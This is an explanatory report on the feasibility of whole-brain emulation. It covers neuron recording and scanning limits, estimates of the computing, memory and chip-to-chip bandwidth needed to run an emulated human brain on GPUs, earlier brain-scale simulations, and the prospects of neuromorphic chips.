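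The two main methods of recording neurons have opposite weaknesses. Fluorescent proteins that light up when a neuron is active can show a million cells in a mouse's cortex at once, but at this scale the microscope takes only about 6 to 10 images per second, too few to catch individual spikes. Electrodes catch spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons near the probe. To map decision-making across the mouse brain, twelve laboratories pooled recordings from 139 mice, covering more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain regions, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Ανατροπή στη νευροεπιστήμη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. They recorded hundreds of neurons at a time, so the map is a composite, not a record of any one mouse's activity.

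Part of the difficulty is that brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Brighter light heats and damages the tissue, and inserting more electrodes destroys some of the cells they are meant to record. Schons estimates that a full recording of a human brain would need 200 samples per second from each neuron, or 17.2 trillion a second in total. That is 860,000 times what he gives as today's limit, which is 20 samples per second from each of a million mouse neurons.

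Scanning dead tissue has no such limits, because laboratories can divide a fixed brain among any number of microscopes and take as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of whole mammalian brains to become possible long before recordings of their activity. In that case, anyone modelling a human brain would have to infer most of its neurons' behaviour from their structure.

### Predicting behaviour from structure

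Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, including Ed Boyden, the co-inventor of expansion microscopy, propose a way to do this in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026). Researchers would measure how synapses and cells behave in living tissue, then image the same tissue with its molecules labelled. A machine-learning system would learn to predict the behaviour from the images. Once trained, it could estimate the behaviour of every synapse in a brain that no one had recorded.

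Some evidence suggests this could work. The size of a synapse and the types of cells it joins predict much of the variation in its strength, at least for some kinds of synapse, and software can use electron microscope images to identify which chemical a synapse releases. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and some that look normal are silent. Kording and colleagues therefore want the labels to show which receptors a synapse has and how they are arranged, and they want the system to give a range of likely values for each synapse instead of a single number.

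The proposal is attractive because slow recording only has to cover enough examples of each component, rather than a whole brain. Kording and colleagues think that means hundreds of kinds of synapse and cell, in several chemical states and under several kinds of interference, such as drugs that block particular receptors. The best data for a single synapse come from putting an electrode on each of the two neurons, making one fire and measuring the effect on the other. This is precise but slow, so Kording and colleagues are counting on newer methods that control and read neurons with light.

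No suitable dataset exists yet. The dataset from a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex records both wiring and activity, but lacks the molecular labels and the controlled interference. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. They say the programme fails if it can't succeed there, which is a fair test, but nobody has run it yet.

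A scan also captures a single moment. It can't show how much dopamine was acting on a circuit when the person died, although the receptors and the cells' machinery give clues to how the circuit would respond to different amounts. Because the scan destroys the brain, nobody could remeasure a synapse that the system had got wrong. If a person's neurons followed unusual rules, the copy would get the average rules of the tissue used to train the system.

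### What reverse engineering can leave out

Working out how the brain does something takes the same kinds of measurement, but much less of each. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish, led by Columbia University, that mapped the wiring of only part of the hindbrain. The team combined this map with other data to build what they call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate.

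Recordings and experiments that switch neurons on and off are at least as important for explaining a brain as for copying one, because an explanation has to account for what the circuit does while the animal behaves. The paired data that Kording and colleagues want would serve both purposes. Payne hopes that a mouse connectome will reveal how brains keep learning throughout life and use so little energy, and that AI developers could borrow the methods. There is reason for caution, since Payne is raising money for the project and neuroscience's standard methods failed when applied to a microprocessor.

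Copying a particular person requires a scan of that person's whole brain. The tracing has to follow long fibres from end to end, and the strength of each synapse matters because it may hold part of a memory. Researchers trying to reverse engineer the brain can instead pool data from many animals, study a cubic millimetre at a time and ignore differences between individuals. With maps of several fly brains now available, biologists can begin to measure how large those differences are.

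## What computer could run an emulated human brain?

The size of the computer needed to run an emulated human brain would depend mostly on the model's level of detail. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the demands by multiplying the number of parts in the model, the number of calculations for each part at each time step, and the number of time steps per second. The table gives their results for a human brain running in real time, with one second of computing producing one second of brain activity. The last two columns show when a $1 billion project could afford the machine. These are the roadmap's dates for a $1 million project, moved earlier by the amount the roadmap gives for the bigger budget.

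| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes | Affordable by, commodity trend | Affordable by, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | 2049 | 2022 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2068 | 2033 |
| Proteome | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2074 | 2037 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2182 | 2100 |

The first row seems to contain an error. The roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP per synapse per step and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s rather than the 10¹⁸ in the table. On the commodity trend, correcting this delays the date by about six years.

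The dates differ so much because the roadmap gives two trends. Computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The slower trend proved more accurate. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, first passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, did so in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a supercomputer at $600 million. Five machines had reached that speed by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), and the fastest was China's LineShine, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The roadmap gives 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the leading machine of 2008, so the record has grown tenfold about every six years. On the supercomputer trend, $1 billion should have bought 10²² FLOP/s by 2022, which is still about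 4,500 times LineShine's speed.

The roadmap's memory forecast was also too optimistic. Its trend implied that $1 billion would buy 8,000 terabytes by about 2005. El Capitan, which came almost twenty years later, has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. The comparison is a little unfair because the trend was for ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower.

An emulated person would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but these would add little to the computing power required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a body with some 600 muscles, and several times that for surroundings convincing to every sense. Together, the body and surroundings would need less than a thousandth of the computing power of a spiking network model of the brain.

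### The 2025 calculation

Zanichelli and colleagues redid the estimate for two models. The simpler one has point neurons and synapses of fixed strength. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion currents, and each synapse has short-term plasticity, meaning a burst of spikes can briefly weaken or strengthen the connection. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which spikes use up a limited stock of transmitter that recovers at rest. The program updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second.

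The datasets behind the report supply the inputs for the more detailed model:

1. One step for a five-compartment neuron takes about 345 FLOP, which is 3.45 million FLOP/s.
2. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
3. One step for a synapse takes about 8 FLOP, which is 80,000 FLOP/s.
4. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. A single synapse takes little computation, but the average neuron has about 2,000 of them. The total is about 70% of the combined speed of all 500 supercomputers on the Top500 list, which Tom's Hardware gives as 1.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

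Both estimates concern electrophysiology, but the 2025 figure is about 700 times lower than the roadmap's 10²². This is mainly because the roadmap assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron, while Zanichelli and colleagues assumed five. They chose five because two to five are often enough to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body, but they say a faithful copy could need hundreds. Their model also leaves out neuromodulators, glia and every form of long-term plasticity. They did not estimate the computing needed to fit the model to data, which could also be large.

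Smaller brains are much easier to run. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that emulating a mouse brain would take 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which a modest cluster could provide. A fly brain would fit on a single modern graphics processor, or GPU.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the computing power needed to emulate a human brain with that of Colossus, an AI cluster that xAI built with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. In theory, Colossus could exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but only by using circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of 16-bit numbers. These circuits suit language models, whereas a brain simulation performs a few different operations on each of many small records scattered through memory. An H100's general-purpose circuits manage about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them would reach 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about half the estimated requirement.

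### Skipping the silent synapses

Most of those 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations achieve very little because the program is clock-driven, so it updates every synapse at every step whether or not a spike has arrived. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and then works out what has happened since the last one. Carlsmith's estimate assumes this shortcut.

This is possible because the quantities in the synapse model decay exponentially between spikes. If a quantity is a distance d from its resting value, then after a time Δt the distance is

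d × e^(−Δt/τ)

where τ is a constant that sets the speed of recovery. One formula replaces thousands of small steps and gives a more accurate answer. The Tsodyks–Markram model has three such quantities: the remaining transmitter, the share of it that the next spike will release, and the current entering the receiving cell. An exponential takes roughly 25 FLOP to compute, so 100 FLOP per spike is a reasonable allowance for all three and the effect of the spike itself.

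At one spike per second, 170 trillion synapses would then need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 800 times less than before. The neurons still need 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because Hodgkin–Huxley currents change continuously and have no such formula. The new total is about 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 44 times less than the old one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the saving for this model as several orders of magnitude, but on their own inputs it can't reach 50 times unless the neurons also need less computation.

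Simpler neuron models would need much less computing power. A point neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, or 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Adding 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse brings the total to between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range, as expected.

Long-term plasticity could use up some of the saving. A learning rule that reacts only to the timing of spikes might add another 100 FLOP per spike, which hardly matters. But if a rule tracked the calcium level at every synapse, using 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, it would need 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, over five times as much as the rest of the model. Updating the calcium level 100 times a second would cut that to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but nobody knows yet how frequent the updates need to be.

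Event-driven programs must also keep track of which spikes are due where, and in a dense network with high firing rates this overhead can cancel much of the gain. Few GPU programs for neuroscience support the method so far.

### Memory runs out before arithmetic

An event-driven program can ignore a silent synapse, but it can't forget it. Suppose that each synapse takes 16 bytes: three 32-bit numbers for its state and a 32-bit address for the neuron that it feeds. An address that short is enough if each synapse sits on the same GPU as its receiving neuron. The whole brain then needs

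1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 16 bytes = 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 2.7 petabytes.

This is near the top of the range of 1 to 3 petabytes given in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Judging by existing software, 16 bytes per synapse is plausible, if a little low. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) placed 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU, so each synapse took at most 25 bytes.

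An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the model would take about 34,000 of them. The arithmetic would take only 4,700 if each ran at its full general-purpose speed. Most of the money would therefore go on chips needed only for their memory.

Bandwidth would be worse still for a clock-driven program. Reading 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so this would take 8 million GPUs, about 40 times as many as the arithmetic requires. An event-driven program avoids most of this traffic. If each arriving spike moves 64 bytes, the total is 1.1 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second, which would take 3,200 GPUs. However, memory delivers scattered records much more slowly than continuous data. At a tenth of full speed, the program would need 32,000 GPUs, nearly as many as the model needs for storage.

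The table gives the number of H100s needed for each of four versions of the model and the rental cost, assuming $2 per GPU per hour. The version with long-term plasticity doubles each synapse's record to 32 bytes. The point-neuron version needs only 6 bytes per synapse, for a 16-bit strength and an address.

| Model | FLOP/s | Memory | GPUs for the arithmetic | GPUs for the memory | Rent per hour |
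|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, event-driven | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 petabyte | 8–300 | 13,000 | $26,000 |
| Five compartments, event-driven | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 petabytes | 4,700 | 34,000 | $68,000 |
| The same with long-term plasticity | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.4 petabytes | 5,000–30,000 | 68,000 | $136,000 |
| Five compartments, clock-driven | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 petabytes | 207,000 | 34,000 | $16 million |

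The rent in the last row is for the 8 million GPUs needed to meet its bandwidth requirement. The gap between computing and memory needs is widest in the first row, where a few hundred GPUs could do the arithmetic for a brain of point neurons, but storing its synapses would take 13,000.

At $68,000 an hour, one emulated person would cost about $600 million a year. That is roughly the price of an exascale supercomputer, so buying one might make more sense than renting. On paper, El Capitan could hold two copies of the five-compartment model, and it has more than five times the arithmetic capacity that the event-driven version needs. If each H100 drew its rated 700 watts, the 34,000 GPUs would use 24 megawatts, over a million times the power a human brain uses.

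Storing each synapse's state in 16-bit numbers would shrink the record to 10 bytes and the machine to about 21,000 GPUs. Deleting the weakest half of the synapses would halve that number, though nobody has tried this on a copy of a brain. Newer GPUs also have more memory than the H100, so fewer would be needed.

Computer memory has long improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, peak processor speed grew about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and did 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. El Capitan is about 42,000 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory. Designers accepted the imbalance because many programs do a lot of arithmetic on each number they load, but brain simulations do very little.

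### Links between chips, and why speed is hard

Chips also have to exchange spikes, which Golosio and colleagues call the main bottleneck in large simulations of point neurons. A neuron's 2,000 or so targets may be spread over hundreds or thousands of chips, so each spike is a tiny message with many addresses, which computer networks handle inefficiently. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons on LineShine in which the average message was 357 bytes. A link approaches full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, and such messages, sent separately, would use about 4% of its capacity. Each of the program's 295,000 or so processes had to reach an average of 19,000 others.

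The remedy uses the time a spike takes to travel along a nerve fibre, which averaged 76 time steps in this model. The program can send a spike at any point before it is due, so it gathers spikes going in the same direction into larger packets and forwards them while the processors do other work. This made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than the standard method of broadcasting every spike to every processor.

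The delays leave much less room for running the emulation faster than real time. In real time, each step lasts 100 microseconds. With 34,000 GPUs, each holds about 2.5 million neurons, and updating them takes 2.5 million × 345 FLOP, or about 13 microseconds at full speed. Even if communication took no time, the emulation could run no more than about eight times faster than real time. Adding GPUs would shorten the arithmetic, but it would also spread the neurons over more chips and increase the traffic between them. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop, and at 100 times real time a step would last one microsecond. Most spikes have delays long enough to tolerate that, but the shortest delay in the model was a single step.

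Small networks avoid the problem because they need few chips. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system that simulates a cortical microcircuit of about 80,000 neurons 20 times faster than real time. A whole human brain has about a million times as many neurons, so the result is weak evidence of how fast an uploaded person could think.

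### Simulations the size of a brain

Programs have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, and more. Izhikevich's run in 2005 took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. IBM's run on the Sequoia supercomputer in 2012 had six times as many neurons as a human brain. In 2013, a team from Germany and Japan used the K computer to simulate about 2% as many neurons as a human brain has. The Fudan University run followed in 2024. In 2025, a group including the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* (2025).

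| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | About 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.6 million processor cores | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 120 |
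| Golosio and colleagues, macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | About 32 |
| Feng and colleagues, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

The last column makes progress look smoother than it was, because the programs did different things. IBM's synapses were either present or absent, and the company said it had not built a realistic simulation of a human brain. Feng and colleagues report that their main runs took about 2,900 seconds of computing, but not how many seconds of brain activity they simulated, so readers can't compare the speed of their program with the others'.

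Fugaku's run was the smallest in the table apart from the macaque model, yet it used by far the most nodes. Its neurons were biophysically detailed, with properties taken from the Allen Institute's databases of real mouse cells. The program sustained about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 9 million neurons, running 32 times slower than real time. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at that speed and around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in real time. The real-time figure is much closer to the roadmap's 10²² than to the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for five compartments. This extrapolation is crude, because human neurons differ from mouse neurons and a better program might need less arithmetic. But it is based on a simulation that ran, and it suggests that five compartments may be too few for a faithful copy.

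A brain simulation may use only a small fraction of a computer's peak speed. The LineShine run sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of its nodes' theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸. If the five-compartment emulation used its 34,000 GPUs no more efficiently, it would run about 13 times slower than real time, and an hour of the person's experience would cost nearly $900,000 instead of $68,000. It would probably do better, because updating Hodgkin–Huxley neurons is regular, heavy arithmetic that GPUs do well, whereas the LineShine model has only point neurons. The true cost is probably between those two figures.

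### Why a brain-sized run is not an emulation

These runs show that existing computers can update and connect 86 billion simple neurons. They are much weaker evidence about whether the same computers could hold a particular person's brain, because the largest runs avoided storing the synapses.

In Feng and colleagues' simulation, synapses never change, and a random number generator sets their targets, strengths and delays. Starting the generator from the same seed produces the same synapses again, so when a neuron fires, the program can regenerate its connections, use them and discard them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of its previous level. Izhikevich also regenerated his wiring to save memory, and Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan software doesn't store information about individual synapses either.

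An emulation can't generate its synapses this way, because it has to store all 170 trillion of one person's actual synapses. The K computer run is a better guide here because it stored its synapses, although it had only about 6% as many as a human brain. Learning would rule out generating them even for a generic brain, since a synapse that changes with experience no longer matches what the generator would produce.

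The wiring in these models is also mostly statistical. For the LineShine run, Feng and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging to set the number of neurons in each part of the brain, and a related method that traces bundles of nerve fibres to set how strongly the parts connect. The cortex had 18,432 parts of almost 900,000 neurons each. Within each part, the program chose connections at random, following typical patterns for the layers of the cortex. Scans of this kind can differ between two people, but they contain no information about individual synapses.

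Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because, they say, there isn't enough evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. They illustrate the model's behaviour with the spikes of 5,638 neurons from one region, which fire steadily in a normal version and in irregular clusters in an epileptic one. This is a reasonable first check, but far weaker than the tests that the model of fly feeding passed. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals that scanners measure in real brains.

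News reports don't always make these limits clear, or even distinguish a run from a plan. The Jülich Research Centre in Germany intends to simulate a network as large as the human cortex on its JUPITER supercomputer, and Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team has demonstrated that such a network could run there. But Golosio and colleagues, who work on this software with the Jülich group, only estimated that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. To test configurations larger than they could run, they had a few processors each build their own share of the network as if the rest existed, and measured the memory and construction time. These tests did not simulate any spikes. The largest network they simulated ran on 1,024 GPUs and had about 2.6 trillion synapses, roughly a fortieth of the planned number.

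Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex whom Tangermann quotes, says people can make simulations the size of a brain but not simulations of the brain. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, still expects to learn something from size alone, because large networks can do things that small ones can't. Both can be right, since simulating a random network as big as a cortex may show how activity spreads through billions of cells, and engineers will need the same methods of moving spikes between chips if they ever get a real brain's wiring.

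## Would brain-like chips change the answer?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but the GPUs needed to hold an emulation of one would draw more than 20 megawatts. Part of this gap comes from using chips designed for a different kind of work. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout, and their designers hope to run brain-like programs with far less energy.

### Why spikes suit ordinary processors badly

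A GPU is fast because it does the same operation on large blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but it can load only about 1.7 × 10¹² of these numbers per second from its main memory. To run at full speed, it has to use each number it loads about 600 times. Multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work in a language model, allows this because each number is used in many multiplications.

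Simulating a spike allows no such reuse. The program makes one small addition at each of about 2,000 synapses, whose records are scattered through memory, and uses each record once. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* explains that programs simulating simple neurons therefore spend most of their time waiting for data. Steve Furber, who led the design of the neuromorphic SpiNNaker machines, compares an ordinary computer to someone opening large parcels one after another, and the brain to someone reading stacks of postcards all at once, according to Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons*.

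### What neuromorphic chips do differently

A neuromorphic chip keeps the synapses in memory beside the circuits that use them. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with 152 small processors, each with 128 kilobytes of its own memory. When a neuron fires, its processor sends a packet of only 40 bits, most of which identify the neuron. Routers copy the packet on its way to every processor that holds one of the neuron's targets. Each of those processors looks up the synapses in its own memory and adds their weights. Idle processors can sleep, and the whole chip uses 0.24 watts when all of them are asleep and about 1.2 watts when all of them are busy with general-purpose work.

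Some chips also use analogue circuits, in which a voltage replaces a number that a program would update. Currents that flow into the same wire add up by themselves, so the circuit doesn't have to calculate their sum. The drawback is that the circuits are fixed. BrainScaleS-2, an analogue chip, has room for 256 synapses per neuron circuit and 131,072 in total. A standard model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface has 300 million synapses, so running it would take more than 2,000 of these chips.

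Digital designs have limits too. TrueNorth and the first Loihi chip restrict the precision of the weights, the length of the delays and the kinds of neuron a programmer can use. Furber's first SpiNNaker machine was built for time steps of one millisecond, and at first it ran the same cortex model 20 times slower than real time because the model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. An emulation on a chip with fixed neuron types could leave out a detail that turns out to matter.

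### The largest systems

The table lists the main digital systems beside the brain.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip (IBM, 2014) | 1 million | 256 million | 0.065 watts |
| Loihi 2, one chip (Intel, 2021) | Up to 1 million | About 110 million | About 2.3 watts |
| Hala Point, 1,152 Loihi 2 chips (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 watts |
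| SpiNNaker2, one chip | Over 150,000 | Varies with the program | 0.2–1.2 watts |
| SpiNNaker2 system at Sandia (2025) | 150–180 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| Darwin Monkey, 960 Darwin3 chips (2025) | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | 86 billion | About 170 trillion | 20 watts |

Zanichelli and colleagues give TrueNorth's size, and the bibliography of *Darwin3* (2023) lists its power. The synapse and power figures for a single Loihi 2 chip are its share of Intel's totals for Hala Point, which is at Sandia National Laboratories. SpiNNcloud (2025) supplied Sandia's SpiNNaker2 machine. The figures for Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey come from eHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025). That title overstates the resemblance, since the machine has only about 50 synapses per neuron.

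The newest systems of 2026 are no bigger than earlier ones. In October SpiNNcloud renamed itself Sparxity and announced a machine, JUBIS, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Sparxity (2026) says JUBIS is designed to use 18 times less energy on event-based machine learning, but this is a target, not a measurement. The company's next chip won't reach a commercial data centre before 2028, according to Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems and Sparxity strengthen Europe’s sovereign AI infrastructure with energy-efficient computing technology* (2026).

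A Chinese chip drew more attention in July, with headlines such as *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026). The chip does one job, reconstructing the folded surface of a brain, and its designers say the comparison with Nvidia's A100 holds only for that, according to Outlook Business' *Chinese Brain Chip Claims to Outperform Nvidia A100 In Brain Mapping Test*.

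### Scaling Hala Point up to a human brain

Judged by neurons, 75 Hala Points would match a human brain and use about 195 kilowatts. But Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, where the brain has about 2,000. Judged by synapses, the calculation is

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses ÷ 1.28 × 10¹¹ per system ≈ 1,330 systems,

which would contain 1.5 million chips and draw up to 3.5 megawatts. Darwin Monkey leads to almost the same answer, at 1,700 machines and 3.4 megawatts.

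The extra systems would be needed only for their memory. Intel says that one Hala Point can process 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. If each neuron fires about once per second, about 170 trillion spikes reach the brain's synapses each second. A single system could in principle process them all, but it could store less than a thousandth of the synapses. GPUs are also limited by memory, but less severely. The point-neuron model in the previous section needs about 13,000 H100s for its memory, and they would draw 9 megawatts. On these figures, Hala Points would cut the power by a factor of about 2.6 but use more than 100 times as many chips.

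Scaling up TrueNorth gives a much lower figure of 43 kilowatts for 664,000 chips. This estimate leaves out the links between chips and assumes TrueNorth's very simple synapses, so I would not rely much on it.

Connecting the machines would be another difficulty. Hala Point can move 3.5 petabytes per second between its processing cores but only 5 terabytes per second between its chips, 700 times less. Spreading a brain over 1.5 million chips would push much more of the traffic onto the slower links between chips. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports that simulating the worm on Loihi 2 took far less energy than a conventional simulation, but adds that storing and routing synapses, rather than the number of neurons, may limit larger models. Intel says Hala Point is not intended for neuroscience modelling.

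### Energy per operation

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Nvidia's H100, which draws 700 watts, does about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on dense matrices of 16-bit numbers and about 10¹¹ on general 32-bit arithmetic. The later B200 does roughly 2 × 10¹² on dense matrices. The comparison depends far more on the estimate of the brain's speed than on which of these two chips is used.

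| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | Brain, FLOP per joule | Compared with an H100 on dense matrices | Compared with an H100 on general arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | GPU about 3 times better | Brain 5 times better |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain 35 times better | Brain 500 times better |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Brain 3,500 times better | Brain 50,000 times better |

All three speeds are within Carlsmith's range, so these numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the brain is more efficient than a GPU at tasks that suit the GPU.

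Intel claims that Hala Point performs more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, or 1.5 × 10¹³ per joule, which would bring it close to the brain's efficiency. Intel measured this on a network with 90% of its connections removed, using random noise as input. The claimed speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second is also about 50 times the rate at which the machine can process synapses, so the machine probably skipped most of the operations counted.

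Some people who forecast AI argue that brains aren't much more efficient than computers, at least not in a way that matters. A computer that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs about $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be cheap if the computer could do skilled work. I'm not convinced by the common reply that the brain's efficiency is a sign of better methods that AI developers have yet to find. If a chipmaker cut the energy per FLOP tenfold tomorrow, nobody would conclude that AI needed fewer scientific breakthroughs, so today's inefficient chips aren't good evidence that it needs more. A better reply is that the comparison with dense matrices overstates the GPU's efficiency, since a program that works like the brain can't use the GPU's matrix circuits well. The brain's 20 watts also powers memory, communication and learning.

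Even for an emulation, electricity is a small part of the cost. The 34,000 GPUs for the five-compartment model would cost $68,000 an hour to rent and would use about $2,400 of electricity in that time. A neuromorphic machine that used no electricity but cost as much to build as the GPUs would hardly make an emulated person cheaper.

### What an emulation would gain

The best evidence comes from running the same cortex model on different hardware. Each time a spike reached a synapse, the first SpiNNaker used about 600 nanojoules (billionths of a joule), an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU used 74, and four Graphcore IPUs used 13. An IPU is a commercial AI chip that has memory beside each core but no special circuits for spikes. It also set the speed record for this model, running 22.7 times faster than real time. The measurements cover different amounts of surrounding equipment, and the SpiNNaker chip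 is much older, but the results suggest that putting memory next to the processors matters more than imitating neurons.

The human brain uses about 0.0001 nanojoules per event, if all 20 watts go to 170 trillion events a second. The IPUs use about 100,000 times as much, which would come to 2.2 megawatts for a whole brain. Like Hala Point, they are short of memory. The model's 300 million synapses needed at least four IPUs, so a brain would need about 2.3 million. Using eight IPUs instead of four also slowed the run to 15.6 times real time at best, because the chips had to communicate more.

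Neuromorphic chips have run models of whole animal brains, though with few synapses. *DarwinWafer* (2025) reports running a mouse-brain model with 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses on 32 chips. A mouse-cortex model with a similar number of neurons, run on the Fugaku supercomputer, had about 50 times as many synapses.

Brain-like chips would help emulation most if point neurons turn out to be detailed enough, because in the event-driven five-compartment model about 95% of the arithmetic goes into the neurons and can't be skipped. Emulation still has more to gain from these chips than AI does, since it has to reproduce the sparse traffic between neurons.

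### Language models on brain-like chips

AI developers can choose programs that fit their hardware, and the leading systems were developed on GPUs and similar accelerators. Scholze and colleagues admit that neuromorphic demonstrations still lag behind mainstream AI. On ordinary neural networks, their chip does at most 2.77 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 2.68 trillion for a small Nvidia computer made for robots and other devices.

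Training is the biggest gap. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) says that researchers usually train a network on GPUs or similar chips and use neuromorphic ones only to run it. Training large spiking networks to a competitive standard is still an open research problem. Spiking language models are also small compared with the largest AI models, which have trillions of parameters. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SpikeGPT, the first to generate text with spikes throughout, whose two versions have 46 million and 216 million parameters.

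Results for running such models are better but mixed:

- *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that ran a language model on several Loihi 2 chips. It used up to 10 times less energy than small GPUs made for portable devices, and ran up to four times as fast. The model's weights could take only three values.
- *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites a spiking model with about 1.5 billion parameters on a reconfigurable chip, which was 19.8 times as energy-efficient as a GPU.
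- *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) ran a spiking model with 194 million parameters on an ordinary GPU. It was four times slower than a version of GPT-2, a conventional language model of similar size, and used about three times as much energy per word fragment.

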